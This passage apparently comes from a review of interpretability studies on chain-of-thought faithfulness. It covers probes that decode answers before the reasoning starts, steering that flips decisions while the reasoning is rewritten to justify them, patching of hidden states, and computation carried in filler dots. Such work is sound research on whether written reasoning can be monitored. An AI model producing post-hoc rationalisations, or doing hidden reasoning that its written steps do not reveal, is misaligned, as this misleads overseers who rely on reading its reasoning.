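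Kudo and colleagues then patched states at level 3 to find which equations the model relied on. Each patch replaced all of one equation's states in a block of four layers with states from a run on a different problem. They kept the original text fixed and let the model generate only one token, either the "5" in "B=5", the "5" in "A=1+5" or the final answer. A patch succeeded if that token changed to the one from the other run.

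In Qwen2.5-7B, patches in the reasoning often changed the final answer, while patches in the problem had little effect. Patching "B=2+3" where the reasoning repeated it could change the value in "B=5", but patching the same equation in the problem did almost nothing. Patches changed a target token only when made in the equation containing it or in the most recent equation that stated information used to compute it. In models outside the Qwen family, the value of B also depended weakly on the problem.

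These results show that the model relies on the written steps once they are there, but not how much it had worked out before writing them. The reasoning repeats the equations from the problem, so the model can use the nearer copy. A patch in the problem also leaves the original numbers in the reasoning, which can counteract the patch. In the lowest layers, replacing every state for a written equation is again close to editing the text.

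Kudo and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that the final answer depends on it. They do not address whether the states in the problem determine what the model writes in its reasoning.

When Llama 3.2 3B gave a wrong value, their probes had often recovered the correct one at an earlier token.

### Answers that probes can read before the reasoning

Other studies have found that the answer can sometimes be decoded before the reasoning begins. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes/no question. They trained probes at the last token before the reasoning to predict the model's eventual answer. They randomly assigned the letters A and B to the two answers, so a probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

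The table gives averages over the five models. The middle column shows how much written reasoning improved the models' accuracy.

| Task | Gain from reasoning | Probe AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this behaviour acceptable? | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Is this statement about sport plausible? | 9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 9.7 points | 0.748 |

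To test whether the models needed their reasoning, the team took correct answers and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed. But when the team used misleading reasoning instead, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model. A model may therefore be able to answer without written reasoning and still follow that reasoning when it is wrong.

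In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied decisions about whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two models trained to reason before answering, on two benchmarks. Before the first reasoning token, probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. Probe performance fell when the reasoning was about 5% complete, then rose to nearly perfect by the end.

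The early probes agreed with the late ones in over 80% of cases. In the rest, the model's decision may have changed, or the early probe may have been wrong. In one of the benchmarks, the list of available tools can be empty, so no sensible call is possible. A classifier given only the prompt might therefore also predict many of the decisions.

### Steering the early answers

Both teams tested whether the early signal affects behaviour by steering along the difference between the average states for the two answers. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering flipped 7–79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives their results at the strongest setting with reasoning on. Each figure is based on 100 examples.

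| Model | Benchmark | From calling a tool to not calling | From not calling to calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering vectors from an unrelated true/false task, with similar activation norms, flipped no decisions. When steering did flip a decision, the reasoning often changed to justify the new choice. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song, but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

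The team took the steering vector from the last token before the reasoning but added it throughout the run, including while the model wrote. The flips therefore do not show that the state before the reasoning had already determined the choice. In all four comparisons, steering flipped fewer of Qwen's decisions with reasoning switched off (18–29%) than with it on. Some of the effect may pass through the written reasoning, or the effect may build up as the model writes more tokens under steering.

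Cox and colleagues also steered at every token after the prompt, including those that give the final answer. The probe's direction always flipped more answers than random perpendicular vectors of the same length. At high strengths, the random vectors flipped about half of the answers, as expected if the model were guessing between two options.

They acknowledge that steering may have acted directly on the answer tokens. In some cases, the steered model wrote mostly correct premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. The changed answer is hard to explain through the text in these cases, but steering at the answer tokens could have caused it. Steering only at the last token before the reasoning would test more directly whether the model uses the early signal.

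### Whether the task explains the conflict

Kudo and colleagues attribute the conflict between their results and those of Cox and colleagues to the difference in tasks. General knowledge can settle whether a statement about sport is plausible, but Kudo and colleagues' problems require several calculations. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this explanation. Before the model began reasoning, probes could read a value that needed no calculation with 100% accuracy, but the best accuracy was lower for values that needed one calculation and lower still for those that needed two. Cox and colleagues' probes also did worst on logical deduction.

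However, the benefit from written reasoning does not reliably predict whether a probe can decode the answer early. Reasoning helped almost as much with sport as with deduction, yet the probes did much better on sport. On deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 points) and had the highest probe AUROC (0.878), while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest (0.688). A model that is bad at a task with or without reasoning may not have a stable early answer for a probe to find.

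The studies also used different standards for counting an answer as decodable. Kudo and colleagues set a threshold of 90% accuracy, while Cox and colleagues counted the sports answers as decodable with an AUROC of 0.91. If the two answers are equally common and their probe scores follow bell curves of the same width, that AUROC corresponds to about 83% accuracy, which would fall below Kudo's threshold. Kudo and colleagues also held the text fixed during their interventions, while the other two teams let it change.

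The task therefore probably explains much of the conflict, but these studies cannot show how much. A cleaner test would use the same model, probe and set of possible answers, and vary only the number of steps each question requires.

### A decision that becomes readable late

A choice between two options can also stay hard to decode until late in the reasoning. *Why2Speak* probed Qwen3-8B's decision to speak or stay silent at four points in its reasoning. The probe's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68 at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, close to the 0.631 of a text classifier. It rose to 0.976 at the end.

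Because this classifier saw only the prompt, the final probe's advantage may come from the written reasoning. This objection applies less to the three earlier points, where the probes predicted the decision little better than the classifier did, even after three quarters of the reasoning.

The probes could still have missed an early decision, because there were only 196 examples and each probe used a single token. Boppana and colleagues found that such probes can miss an answer that attention probes recover. The conversations in the main test were also only three lines long. On complete conversations, the probes detected a modest signal before the reasoning began, and the text classifier did not account for that signal.

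The model represented some information about the conversation before it started reasoning. At that point, a probe could identify which of five kinds of contribution the conversation needed, such as correcting a fact or defining a term, with 51% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 34% by the end of the reasoning. In a version of the model fine-tuned to decide without reasoning, the decision could be read at the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. The late onset is therefore specific to how the original model makes this decision when it reasons.

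### Corrupting one written step at a time

Ye and colleagues looked for the steps that matter most by editing the text instead of the states. They introduced an error into one step, deleted all the steps after it, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. If $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of its strongest competitor, scaled to make models comparable, the effect of the error is

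$$100 \times \frac{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{|m_{\text{original}}|}$$

Across three models and three tasks, they report that the effect peaked 70–85% of the way through the reasoning. They interpret this as a horizon after which further steps contribute little. But the edit both introduces an error and removes every step after it, so an error in step 2 of 6 removes four steps, while an error in step 5 removes only one. One could isolate the effect of the error by comparing each corrupted text with a correct text cut off at the same step.

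On a logic task, Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of questions correctly, but corrupting its written reasoning increased its preference for the right answer by about half on average. This supports the idea that some questions need no written steps. The model seems to have had another way to reach the answer, and the original reasoning may even have interfered with it.

### Moving reasoning states into a direct answer

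We can also test what the states contain by removing the written reasoning. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, did this with 1,319 school mathematics problems. They ran each problem twice, asking once for step-by-step reasoning and once for only the answer. They then copied the state of one reasoning token into the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model write freely.

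| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy without reasoning | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Problems solved by at least one patch | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The patches even recovered the right answer to most of the problems that the models got wrong with reasoning. But in the last row, a problem counts as solved if any of its patches worked. The team tested every other layer and the final one, so 100 tokens of reasoning in a 32-layer model give about 1,700 patches. If each patch had only a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Individual patches worked much less often, between 18% and 33% of the time across Llama's layers.

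When a patch made Llama write out full reasoning, the model reached the right answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it gave only a final answer, which is hardly more than the 8.7% without a patch. Most successful patches therefore seem to have worked by making the model reason in writing, since the question was still in the prompt and the model could solve it from scratch.

The effect of the donor token's position supports this interpretation. In Llama, states from the first quarter of the reasoning worked 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter, although the later states should contain more of the solution. When the model had enough room to write, it solved 71–80% of problems with states from the best single location in the first quarter. States from verbs and names also worked better than those from most kinds of numbers and mathematical symbols, perhaps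 because they make the model continue in prose.

When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, states from the last quarter solved the most problems, but only after the researchers combined the results from at least 50 locations. Some late states may therefore contain the answer, though not at a consistent location.

As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length. The right answer appeared in only 20.7% of these cases, so the content of the state usually mattered. However, this control does not distinguish information about the solution from a general tendency to reason step by step. A better test would be to patch in a state from the model's reasoning about a different problem. If that worked equally well, the original patch probably had not transferred anything specific to the solution.

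### Filler tokens that carry no content

The text of filler tokens, such as a row of dots, contains no information about the answer, so a probe cannot read the answer from it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) describe how the evidence on whether filler helps models has changed. In 2023, Lanham and others found that replacing reasoning with dots did not help commercial models. More recently, Greenblatt found that newer models benefit from filler on multi-step questions.

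Brauer and colleagues tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, by putting filler such as dots, counting or the alphabet between the question and the answer. On a task that required recalling a fact and adding a number to it, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72%. On systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% in DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% in Kimi K2. The three kinds of filler worked about equally well. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler before the question did not help.

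The model can also write the filler itself. The team told Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, to avoid reasoning in words. It wrote filler in 71% of attempts, and in those cases its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

The team used the logit lens to see what the filler states contained. It applies the model's final output step to a state from an earlier layer to show which tokens that state favours. One task asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The first number appeared most strongly at the first few filler dots, and the second appeared later. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer, but only when the model answered correctly. Both numbers were still decodable when it answered wrongly, so the model seems to have failed at the addition.

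Filler tokens such as dots give a model more positions to work with, but they don't carry results back to the lower layers as written intermediate values do. With filler, the intermediate values in the systems of equations appeared at successively higher layers, in the same order as without filler. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

Brauer and colleagues then tested whether the answer depended on the filler states. At the filler positions only, they replaced the keys and values, which later tokens read through attention, with those from a donor question. The donor and recipient questions added the same number to different facts. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's possible next tokens, but it became the model's answer only 13% of the time. The model could still attend to the original question,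 which may be why the patch did not succeed more often.

In the task with two facts, the team compared positions within the filler, using 405 pairs of questions that differed only in the first fact, with 50 dots in each question. Replacing all the filler moved the donor's answer up 70 places. Replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was most often decodable moved it up 65 places, or 93% as far. Replacing the other 41 positions moved it up only 12 places and never produced the donor's answer.
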